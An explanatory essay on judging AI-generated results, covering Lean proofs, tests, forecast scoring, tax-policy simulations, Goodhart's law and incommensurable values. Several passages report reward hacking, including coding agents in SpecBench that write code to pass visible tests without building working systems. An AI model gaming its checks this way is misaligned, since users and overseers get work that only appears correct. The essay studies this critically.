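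A Lean check also doesn't certify the argument written in English. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions of the fluid flow equations can blow up does not correspond to the written proof. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reports a milder mismatch in Anthropic's formal proof, where the final statement is right but some intermediate results differ from those in the papers it draws on. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is still true, but the mismatch matters to readers who want to learn from the written version.

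### Programs and forecasts

Programmers usually test a program by running it on some inputs for which they know the right output, which is a weaker test than a proof. Huyen's example is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it doesn't return 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. But a function that returns 5 for every pair of numbers also passes that test. More tests would catch it, though no finite list covers all the pairs. So passing the tests is evidence that a program is right, but not proof.

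The score can also depend on how many attempts a model gets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems for testing AI models, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts passes all its tests. Suppose that out of ten problems, one model solves five on the first attempt and six within ten attempts, while another solves four on the first attempt and eight within ten. The first model scores higher at k = 1 and the second at k = 10. A programmer who can test programs automatically might prefer the second, but someone who has to try each program on a live website would want the first.

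A forecast can be checked against what happens, but only after the event, so a forecast about 2100 can't be checked in time to help anyone choose a plan now. A single event also can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, because events that a good forecaster rates at 70% should fail to happen about three times in ten. The evaluator therefore has to score many forecasts together, and there is more than one way to do it.

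Suppose it rains ten days in a row. Ann gave a 99% chance of rain on nine of the days and 1% on the other, while Ben gave 65% every day. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). The logarithmic score adds up −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. Ann wins on the Brier score, 0.98 to 1.23, but Ben wins on the logarithmic score, 4.31 to 4.70.

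Both scores are valid, since under either one forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the other, and the penalty is infinite when a forecaster calls an event impossible and it then happens. Someone deciding when to evacuate a valley might want such heavy penalties, but they might be too severe for forecasts used to decide when to hang out the washing.

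### When there is no answer key

Huyen describes three ways to evaluate AI systems that outperform their evaluators. The first is functional correctness, which means checking whether the system did what it was supposed to do, such as winning the game or passing the tests. Huyen considers this the most reliable method and recommends it wherever it is available. Human preferences influence the choice of task, but they don't affect the score after that.

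The second is comparative evaluation, in which an evaluator sees two outputs and picks the better one. When people choose, the method relies on their preferences. That suits songs, because someone who can't give either of two songs a mark may still know which they like more. It suits factual questions badly, such as Huyen's example of whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, because a vote between "yes" and "no" would only show which answer people prefer.

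The third approach uses one AI model to judge another's output. Whether it rests on preferences depends on what people ask the judge to do and how they check it. They often check it against human opinion. In a 2023 study that Huyen cites, GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This shows that the judge's ratings reflect people's tastes, and they may reflect people's mistakes too. Judges also have their own faults. GPT-4 and an early Claude model both rated answers of about 100 words with factual errors above correct answers half as long.

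Only functional correctness can be judged without relying on what anyone likes, but it requires a task with a definite measure of success. Huyen asks how one would define a "good" essay.

### What a correct proof can lack

Someone who has checked all 900 lines of the chess problem knows that White wins, but may have no idea why. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

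He had also seen that correct results can drive people out of a field. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years most other people had left the area. Plenty of questions remained, but his papers gave others the results without the ways of thinking behind them, and newcomers had the impression that he was answering everything. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think about them.

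OpenAI's October release raised the same problem on a larger scale. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain systems of equations, even a very rough approximate solution is hard to find. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcast about the Topic* that almost no human yet understood any of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper unreadable without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness".

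Three weeks later Moshkovitz was giving talks about the proof, after studying it with several colleagues and an OpenAI model. Four researchers wrote an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, and Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of Claude's operator. So a proof that nobody understands when it appears may be understood later. But these were among the most famous problems in their fields, and experts may be less eager to explain the other seven hundred papers.

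Lean doesn't test whether a theorem matters either. It would accept a proof that 83 × 97 = 8,051 just as it would accept a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. One of OpenAI's results is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that takes time proportional to n(log n)^0.9999999999999 on an input of size n. The usual method takes time proportional to n log n. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the new algorithm soon, but he thinks the ideas in these papers will have practical value once people understand them.

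For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper to have a video in which a human author explains it. Each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reason that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and a conference gains little from speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. The number of submissions has also grown, from about 800 for each of the two previous meetings to 1,665 on STOC's list for 2027.

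Authors may use AI for the research and even for the slides. But under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected. The rule would be a poor test of whether theorems are true, but it makes sense for people choosing whom to listen to for a week. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and a journal whose only aim was a reliable stock of theorems could reasonably do without them.

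### Where values come in

Values have almost no bearing on whether a solution to a problem like these is correct. For example, Claude's operator lacks an invariant subspace regardless of what anyone thinks of AI companies.

Whether a proof is correct still depends on the rules used to check it. One of Lean's three standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof use objects without saying how to construct them. Constructivist mathematicians hold that a proof that something exists should show how to construct it, so they would not accept every proof that passes Lean's check. They can still agree that the conclusion of such a proof follows from Lean's axioms.

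The rules also don't determine which problems to work on. Somebody had to pick the roughly 4,000 problems on which OpenAI tried its model. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that anyone may try a maths problem, even a company people hate. Both positions are about what is worth doing and who may do it, so checking proofs can't settle the disagreement.

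People may also choose problems *because* they have tests, which Huyen compares to looking for a lost key under the lamppost. Choosing problems this way excludes what planners call "wicked" problems, which have no agreed test. Proving many theorems does not show that a system would be good at those problems, or at ethics.

Values matter again when both solutions are correct. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of n. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on that number as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor.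 Since 4/3 is more than 5/4, Anthropic's bound is higher for large enough n, and so closer to the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes.

Anthropic's proof is therefore better by strength of result, which is a matter of fact. But a lecturer would prefer whichever proof is easier to explain, and a researcher hoping to prove P ≠ NP, a more famous related conjecture, would prefer the one whose method is more likely to extend to it. Unless one proof is best in all these ways, the ranking depends on what people want from a proof.

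A failed proof can be more useful than a correct one for some purposes. Gallardo and Cowen withdrew their solution to the invariant subspace problem, then published part of the work in 2016 without claiming a solution. That part contained an operator that gave other mathematicians a new way to approach the problem.

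## Turning a value into a measure

Housing policy has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called such problems "wicked", meaning hard to pin down rather than evil, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of chess and mathematics. Solutions to a wicked problem can be judged better or worse, but not true or false.

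A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. An official who thinks people sleep on the streets because rents are too high sees a housing problem, while one who blames untreated addiction sees a medical problem, and each formulation suggests a solution. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A city that halves the number of people sleeping rough could try to halve it again. And there is no ultimate test of a solution, because a policy continues to have effects over time. A rent subsidy might house a thousand families this year and push up everyone's rent over the next ten years.

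Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to talk about "optimal solutions" to social problems without first imposing "severe qualifications". A moral realist can reject their further claim that there is no objective definition of equity. But anyone who wants a computer to search for the best tax policy has to impose some qualifications, whatever they think about moral facts. In practice they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value they care about.

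### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a program to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Four workers moved around a map, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. They differed in skill, so the least skilled earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earned 22.2. Each worker learned by trial and error to maximise its utility, which rose with its coins (each extra coin adding less than the one before) and fell with its labour. The low-skilled workers ended up gathering materials and selling them to the most skilled worker, who built houses.

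Another program, the planner, set the taxes:

1. At the start of each of ten tax periods, the planner chose a tax rate for each of seven income brackets.
2. The workers gathered, traded and built.
3. At the end of the period, the simulation collected the taxes and shared the revenue equally among the workers.

The planner could see what the workers earned and owned, but not how skilled they were. The planner and the workers learned at the same time, so each tax change affected how much the workers built, which in turn affected which taxes worked best. To keep this from becoming chaotic, the team first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

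The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity was the total number of coins the workers held, and equality was

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini

Here N is the number of workers. The Gini index is the sum of the gaps in coins between every pair of workers, with each gap counted twice, divided by 2N times the total number of coins. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything.

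The team compared the planner with no taxes, the US federal rates of 2018, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to taxes. The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, which came second. Under the planner, equality was 47% higher and output was 11% lower than with no taxes. Someone who cared only about output would therefore have chosen the economy without taxes.

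In the journal version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) tried a second objective, the workers' average utility with more weight on those with low incomes. With four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on utility. With ten workers, the leads shrank to 8.6% and 2%. Which of the two human-designed systems did better depended on the objective. The Saez formula always beat the US rates on utility but often lost to them on equality times productivity.

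The 2020 study also tested one of the AI's tax schedules on people, who played a version of the game online for real money. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and better than all three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. But the players could not trade, and some trapped others in corners, which the simulated workers never learned to do. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse using the schedule in the real economy.

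### What the formula counts

Two tax plans for an economy of three people show how much depends on the measure.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10, 30, 50 | 14, 16, 20 |
| Output | 90 | 50 |
| Equality | 0.556 | 0.88 |
| Equality × output | 50 | 44 |
| Lowest income | 10 | 14 |

Under plan A the gaps are 20, 20 and 40, which add up to 80, or 160 when each counts twice. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 90 gives a Gini index of 0.296. Multiplying that by 3/2 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.556.

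Plan A does better on output and on the product, while plan B does better on equality and on the lowest income. The product is one possible compromise between output and equality, and it looks fair. Someone who cared more about equality could square it before multiplying, which puts plan B ahead, 38.7 to 27.8.

With three people, the product always equals twice the lowest income plus the middle income, so plan A scores 2 × 10 + 30 = 50. The highest income has no effect. If the richest person under plan A earned 500 instead of 50, output would rise to 540, equality would fall to 0.093, and the product would still be 50. With four workers, as in the original simulation, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The richest worker's extra earnings therefore raise the score only if taxes pass some of them on to others. Giving no weight to the highest income may be reasonable,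 but it is a moral judgment, and people who agreed to "balance equality and productivity" might not realize they had made it.

The formula also leaves out labour. If a policy made everyone work twice as long for 10% more coins, the score would go up by 10%. Socher, one of the researchers, has since pointed out that the planner could have met its objective while destroying the environment or making everyone miserable.

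### What later studies added

Later researchers have reused both the simulated economy and the measure. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) compares newer planners in that economy and uses the product of equality and productivity as its indicator of overall social welfare. One rival planner pursued equality in a way that markedly reduced productivity, so it counted as worse on this measure, though a strong egalitarian might have preferred it.

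Other researchers have replaced the simple workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers with invented biographies and skills based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success. In one version, the workers voted at the end of each year on whether to replace the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, including the Saez formula.

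These results depend on how closely the simulated workers behave like real ones. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated tourist district in Nepal and gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each. The agents spent 3–4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20–50%. A government that tested a tax rebate on such agents would badly underestimate how much of it people would spend. Real taxpayers can also respond in ways a simulation leaves out, such as emigrating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's lead depends on the chosen welfare function and on nobody responding in ways the model doesn't include.

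### Why more optimisation can make things worse

If someone fixed the simulation, a more powerful planner would find policies with higher scores, but those policies would not necessarily be better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, quote Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

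*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a numerical example in which an AI system can give three answers to a question. A good answer, with a true quality of 0.9, and a mediocre one, with a quality of 0.6, each come up 49% of the time. A bad one, with a quality of 0.4, comes up 2% of the time. The evaluator can't observe quality directly and uses a score that is 60% quality and 40% something irrelevant, perhaps how confident the answer sounds. The good, mediocre and bad answers get 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on the irrelevant part, so their total scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so anyone who tried it on a few dozen answers would probably trust it, even though it ranks the rare bad answer highest.

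The system can optimise harder by writing more answers and keeping the one with the highest score:

| Answers written | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With five attempts, the system usually avoids the mediocre answer, and quality improves. With a hundred, it nearly always finds and keeps the bad answer, even if it has no wish to cheat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of AI models. Early on, a high score goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality.

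The size of the gap between score and quality depends on the units of the score, so a gap of 0.17 means little by itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests that a better warning sign is a score that rises while a separate assessment of the work gets worse. That happens here as the number of attempts increases from five to a hundred.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But in the same model, there is always some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present situation.

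*SpecBench* (2026) documents a recent case among coding agents, AI systems that write software. The agents could see one set of tests but not another. Nearly all of them did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, which checked whether the program would work in real use. The weaker agents in particular tended to write code that handled each tested feature without building the underlying system properly.

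The stronger models in this study had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, though none had a gap of zero. This need not contradict Goodhart's law, because a system can be stronger in two ways. It can search harder for a high score, which makes it more likely to find ways of scoring well without doing well, or it can better understand what people wanted, which makes it less likely to need them. A superintelligence would presumably be stronger in both ways, and the coding results don't establish which effect would be larger. Improving the measure also helps, but in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest model with the better reward design still had a reward hacking rate of 11.9%.

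### Chang's objection to proxies

According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that non-evaluative proxies cannot approximate values across different circumstances. A non-evaluative proxy is a quantity, such as income, that people can measure without judging whether anything is good. Chang's objection applies even when nobody is optimizing the proxy, whereas Goodhart's law is compatible with a good proxy being safe as long as nobody optimizes it too hard. She thinks AI built on non-evaluative proxies can achieve impressive results in the short term but is guaranteed to diverge from human values in the long term.

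For example, two countries might have exactly the same spread of incomes. In one, everyone earns little when young and more as they get older. In the other, income depends on which family a person was born into. The equality formula gives both countries the same number, although most people would call the second much less fair. An economist could fix this by using lifetime incomes, but then a monk who chose poverty counts the same as someone who was too ill to work. The economist could fix that too, but someone would think of another case the formula gets wrong.

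Chang's claim that proxies will *necessarily* fail may be too strong. Many philosophers accept that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If they are right, a complete enough description of the non-evaluative facts would in principle track value perfectly. But nobody could write that description down, and Chang's objection to proxies is much more convincing when applied to formulas short enough to use.

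Chang proposes "value-based" AI, which would mostly avoid such proxies and work with evaluative facts directly. It would also have to be "small" AI. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this might work in recruitment, where people would program evaluative criteria into the system and it would refer hard choices back to them. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* explains that a choice is hard when neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good. Chang (2021) argues in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* that if machines can't learn to internalise human values, we must accept that AI will be of limited use to us.

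A recruitment system may not be able to do without proxies. To decide whether an applicant shows promise, it would have to look at evidence such as grades and previous jobs. But it could treat them only as evidence of promise, not as the target. An employer who learns that the exam questions leaked will disregard the grades, while a system that only maximises grades would keep choosing the applicants with the highest ones.

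### Several measures, learned measures and revision

Defenders of proxies can reply that nobody has to rely on just one. A government could publish output, equality, the lowest income and the hours people work, without combining them. This would have exposed the policy that doubled everyone's hours. A measure that the system isn't optimising for is also a useful check, as the hidden tests were for the coding agents. But with several measures there is often no overall winner. If plan A has higher output, while plan B has more equality and a higher lowest income, it would be silly to declare plan B the winner by two to one, because anyone could change the count by adding another measure.

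Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents designed to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify when options are incommensurable. If Wang is right, such an agent could set out the trade-off between plans A and B, but people couldn't rely on it to recognise that the choice was theirs to make.

Another reply is that machines can learn the objective from people. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used votes instead of a formula for fairness. In each round of a game, one player received 10 coins and three others received between 2 and 10. The players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew before a planner shared it out. Participants tried two ways of sharing the fund and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained programs to imitate how people played and voted, then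 trained an AI planner to win these programs' votes.

Without a written definition of fairness, the planner learned to reward people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, so someone who gave 2 coins out of 2 did better than someone who gave 5 out of 10. It also gave almost nothing back to people who contributed little. When new participants played, this rule won more votes than the researchers' rules or the human planners' rules.

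The votes are still a proxy. Poorer players outnumber rich ones three to one, so a majority could favour a rule that treats the rich player unfairly, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of the majority". Goodhart's law also applies to learned objectives, as in the example with the three answers, which was about AI systems trained on human preferences.

The last reply is that people can correct a measure when it goes wrong. In a later version of the voting experiment, the researchers started with a random rule for sharing the fund, collected votes, trained a new rule and tried it on new players. They repeated these steps, so no single round had to get the objective right. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives that people had designed.

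Revision works well in a game that lasts a few minutes. Rittel and Webber thought that wicked problems don't allow this kind of trial and error, because every attempt has consequences that planners can't undo. This is more true of some policies than others. A government can change a tax rate back the following year, but if the tax closed a town's only factory, that may not reopen it.

Someone also has to notice that the measure has gone wrong, and the measure itself may not show it. The original AI Economist scored better than any of the alternatives on its own measure. But according to Tacchetti and colleagues, it set tax rates above 50% at every income level and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes, which they thought voters and governments were unlikely to accept.

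## When neither solution is better

When a government publishes several measures instead of one, two plans may each do better on some of them. People can usually weigh the results and decide which plan is better. But sometimes they seem to know everything relevant about both plans and still can't say that either is better.

Ruth Chang thinks the plans may not be equally good even if neither is better and no one has missed anything, a possibility most people would overlook. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics have wrongly assumed that values are like lengths, in that one must be greater than, less than or equal to another.

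Several different situations can look like a tie:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The two are exactly as good as each other | Two £20 notes |
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Two sealed envelopes of cash |
| Vagueness | The words have no sharp boundary, so there is no definite answer | Whether a man with thinning hair is bald |
| Incommensurability | No common unit measures both | A great novel is better than a dull song, but not by any number of units |
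| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison holds | A career in law and a career in music, according to Joseph Raz |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equal, but they are still comparable | Mozart's creativity and Michelangelo's, according to Chang |

Philosophers use these words in different ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, begins with the idea that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", which is the sense in the table. Others, including Wang, call two options incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal, a definition that covers both incomparability and parity.

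### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a city wants to redevelop its old harbour. Human planners propose keeping the market, workshops and narrow streets, and fitting 1,000 new homes around them. A superintelligent system proposes clearing the site and building 4,000 homes around a park. The plans cost the same, and everyone knows exactly what each would lead to. Many people might still find neither plan better than the other.

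The small-improvement argument tries to show that the plans are not equally good either:

1. The AI's plan is neither better nor worse than the human plan.
2. The AI's plan with fifty extra homes is better than the AI's plan without them.
3. The AI's plan with fifty extra homes is still not better than the human plan.
4. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.

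Therefore, the two original plans were not equally good. If they had been, the fifty homes would have made one plan better than the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, there were hints of this argument in the 1950s, and Ronald de Sousa discussed a version about preferences in 1974. Raz applied it to careers in 1986, and Chang later named it.

The second premise is hard to doubt if the extra homes cost nothing and spoil nothing, and the fourth seems to be part of what "equally good" means. The first and third are easier to question, because they rest on people's sense that neither plan is better, and people can miss a real difference. Someone holding a 5 kg parcel in one hand and a 5.04 kg parcel in the other may not feel that the second is heavier, and they probably still won't if a ten-gram coin is added to the first.

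Failing to see which plan is better is therefore not enough for the argument to succeed. Even if it does succeed, it shows only that neither plan is better and that the two are not equally good. Some fourth relation might still hold between them.

### Better in what respect?

"Better" must also mean better in the same respect in all four premises. Chang holds that a comparison makes no sense without a covering value, the respect in which two things are compared. For example, nobody can say whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue, because tastiness applies to neither.

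In the harbour case, the AI's plan is better at housing people, and the human plan is better at keeping a neighbourhood together. Comparing the plans is difficult only under a broader covering value that includes both of these, such as how good a place the harbour would be to live in.

A city can always find one plan better than the other by choosing a narrow enough covering value, such as the number of homes. But if it wanted to know which plan would make the harbour a better place to live, it can't find out by counting homes.

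### Four explanations

Raz thought that the options in such cases can't be compared. In his example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career still wouldn't seem better than the musical one.

Raz also thought that some relationships depend on people refusing to compare them with money. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz thought that believing companionship and money can't be compared is part of being capable of such companionship. He did not explain the indignation by saying that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. If he was right, any fair price a machine calculated for the month would rest on a misunderstanding of marriage. Chang objects that Raz's view makes incomparability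 depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

Chang's own explanation is parity. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she describes her argument as one by elimination: it rules out ignorance and the other explanations, leaving a fourth relation. To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

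Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain from a heap never seems to leave something that isn't a heap. This is a serious problem for the sculptor argument, though parity might exist even if the argument fails.

John Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague. Counting homes doesn't settle which harbour plan is better, just as counting hairs doesn't settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome also argues that if "better" is vague, the plans can't be incomparable. Suppose they are, and the AI adds homes to its plan one at a time until it is clearly better. Surely no single home can turn a plan that isn't better into one that is. So for some versions it must be indeterminate whether the AI's plan is better, even though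 it is false that the human plan is better.

But Broome also accepts a "collapsing principle", by which if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B *is* better than A. The indeterminate versions would then be definitely better, which is a contradiction. Broome concludes that the plans were never incomparable. Critics have offered many counterexamples to the principle, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* presents a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

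The last explanation is that one plan is better or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Wang rejects this for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Derek Parfit similarly thought that some comparisons are imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

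But someone could know every consequence of a choice without knowing how much each consequence matters. A moral realist can easily accept this, since there could be moral facts that nobody has noticed. An antirealist would have to say that people don't know what their own values imply, which does happen. So ignorance is difficult to rule out in any particular case, but it is also hard to see why there must always be a hidden ranking.

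### What more intelligence could find

If the harbour plans are incomparable or on a par, even a superintelligence can't find out which is better, because neither is. It might explain why the question has no answer, as Euclid did when he proved that there is no largest prime number. If "better" is vague, a superintelligence could identify the borderline cases. People could then agree on a more precise meaning, but they would be choosing that meaning rather than discovering it.

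If people merely lacked information, a superintelligence could help a great deal. It might show that the market's customers would soon have moved elsewhere anyway, so the human plan would preserve little except the buildings. Someone who had thought that neither plan was better might then prefer the AI's plan. In that case, the two plans were never a good example of incomparability.

A superintelligence could also make one plan much better. Wang uses a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose it is permissible to value the old harbour at anything from 2,000 to 5,000 new homes. The AI's plan provides 3,000 more homes than the human plan, so each plan is better on some permissible valuations. Fifty extra homes raise the difference to 3,050 and don't change this. But if the difference rises above 5,000,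 the AI's plan is better on every permissible valuation. The exact limits are unrealistic, but the model shows why a large improvement can make one plan better overall even when a small one doesn't.

Or the system might find a third plan, such as building 4,500 homes on disused railway land and restoring the harbour as well. This plan could be better than both of the others, even though those two still couldn't be ranked against each other.

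A third option isn't always an improvement, though. *D2VBench* (2026) tested language models on everyday dilemmas with a fixed set of options. In a sample of 100 answers that matched none of the options, 62 referred the problem to formal channels such as the police or the courts. The other 38 offered moral statements with little practical advice. Calling the police is sometimes right, but it can also be a way to avoid choosing.

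Knowing more can even remove a ranking, which follows from a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose the city has to hire one of two contractors before a coin toss. The first will build the AI's plan if the coin lands heads and the human plan if it lands tails, and will plant fifty extra trees either way. The second will build the human plan on heads and the AI's plan on tails, with no extra trees. Both contractors offer an even chance of each plan, but only the first adds trees, so it seems obvious that the city should hire the first, and Hare agrees.

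But suppose a superintelligence predicts that the coin will land heads. The city is then choosing between the AI's plan with extra trees and the human plan, and neither is better. Neither option is better if it predicts tails, either. The city had a clear reason to hire the first contractor only while nobody knew how the coin would land.

### Choosing without a ranking

The city can still choose a plan. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. If the harbour plans are incomparable, neither passes the first test, but both pass the second. Chang disagrees that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. She thinks some positive relation must hold between the options, and she counts parity as one.

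In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a reader of McCay doubts that incomparability should affect what anyone does. Even someone who thinks two options are probably incomparable should allow some chance that they aren't, and could act on that chance. A 6% chance that the AI's plan is better and a 4% chance that the human plan is better might be a reason to choose the AI's plan. But it would be a weak reason, and there would be none if the chances and stakes were the same on both sides.

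Repeated choices are riskier. Suppose the city picks the human plan, and then an AI agent offers to swap it for a version of the AI's plan with 3,950 homes instead of 4,000. Neither plan is better, so the city accepts. The agent then offers to swap that for the human plan with 950 homes instead of 1,000, and the city accepts again, for the same reason. Each swap seemed permissible, but the city now has a worse version of the plan it started with.

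Broome says the city should stick to its first choice unless it is willing to repudiate it. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options on a par can create a new reason to stay with it. On either view, an agent that makes many such choices needs to keep track of its earlier ones.

### How AI systems handle such choices

McCay, a legal scholar, proposes "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability" for AI. He suggests that a system would be only "superish" intelligent if it excelled at some cognitive tasks but couldn't rationally resolve conflicts between very different values. This standard seems fair if resolving a conflict means recognising that there is no ranking and choosing sensibly, but not if it means finding a ranking where none exists.

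Such a test is hard to design. An optimiser that adds up weighted scores always ranks one option higher or both as equal. One that lists every option not beaten on all criteria can fail to rank two options even when one is clearly better. Wang points out that it would list both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since only the second provides cake. Wang also argues that no study has shown that language models can identify incommensurable options, because choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

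Researchers have tested the easier question of whether models notice when their instructions don't determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, asked AI judges to compare pairs of answers on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as correctness and brevity. The instructions allowed the judges to name a winner only if one answer passed every criterion the other passed and at least one more. Six models with no reasoning step handled every clear case correctly, but when the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it had picked the one that won on more criteria, which the instructions prohibited.

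With reasoning on, three models made only 2 such errors in 9,720 judgments. The stronger GPT-6.1-sol made none in 400 when it had the rule and the full text of the answers. But when the instructions didn't explain how to handle conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it was assuming.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) reports a similar habit. Suppose someone likes apples best, then pears, plums and figs. That ranking doesn't tell us whether they would prefer an apple and a fig to a pear and a plum. On such questions, four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it was one item against twenty. When the models could write programs to find the answer, they built the same assumption into the code and got every such question wrong. Offering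 "not enough information" as an answer helped, but on a related task it led one model to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient.

In both studies, someone could rank the options by supplying the missing weights or preferences. The studies therefore tested whether models notice that a standard is incomplete, not whether they recognise options that remain unranked even under a complete standard.

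*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, with a coin flip as a third option. People often chose the coin, but the models, which are now dated (e.g. GPT-4o), rarely did. Smaller models trained on human decisions chose it more often, but over 60% of those choices were in cases where the people hadn't chosen it. It's also unclear what people mean by choosing the coin, since they might think the patients are equal, think they can't be compared, or not want to be responsible for the decision.

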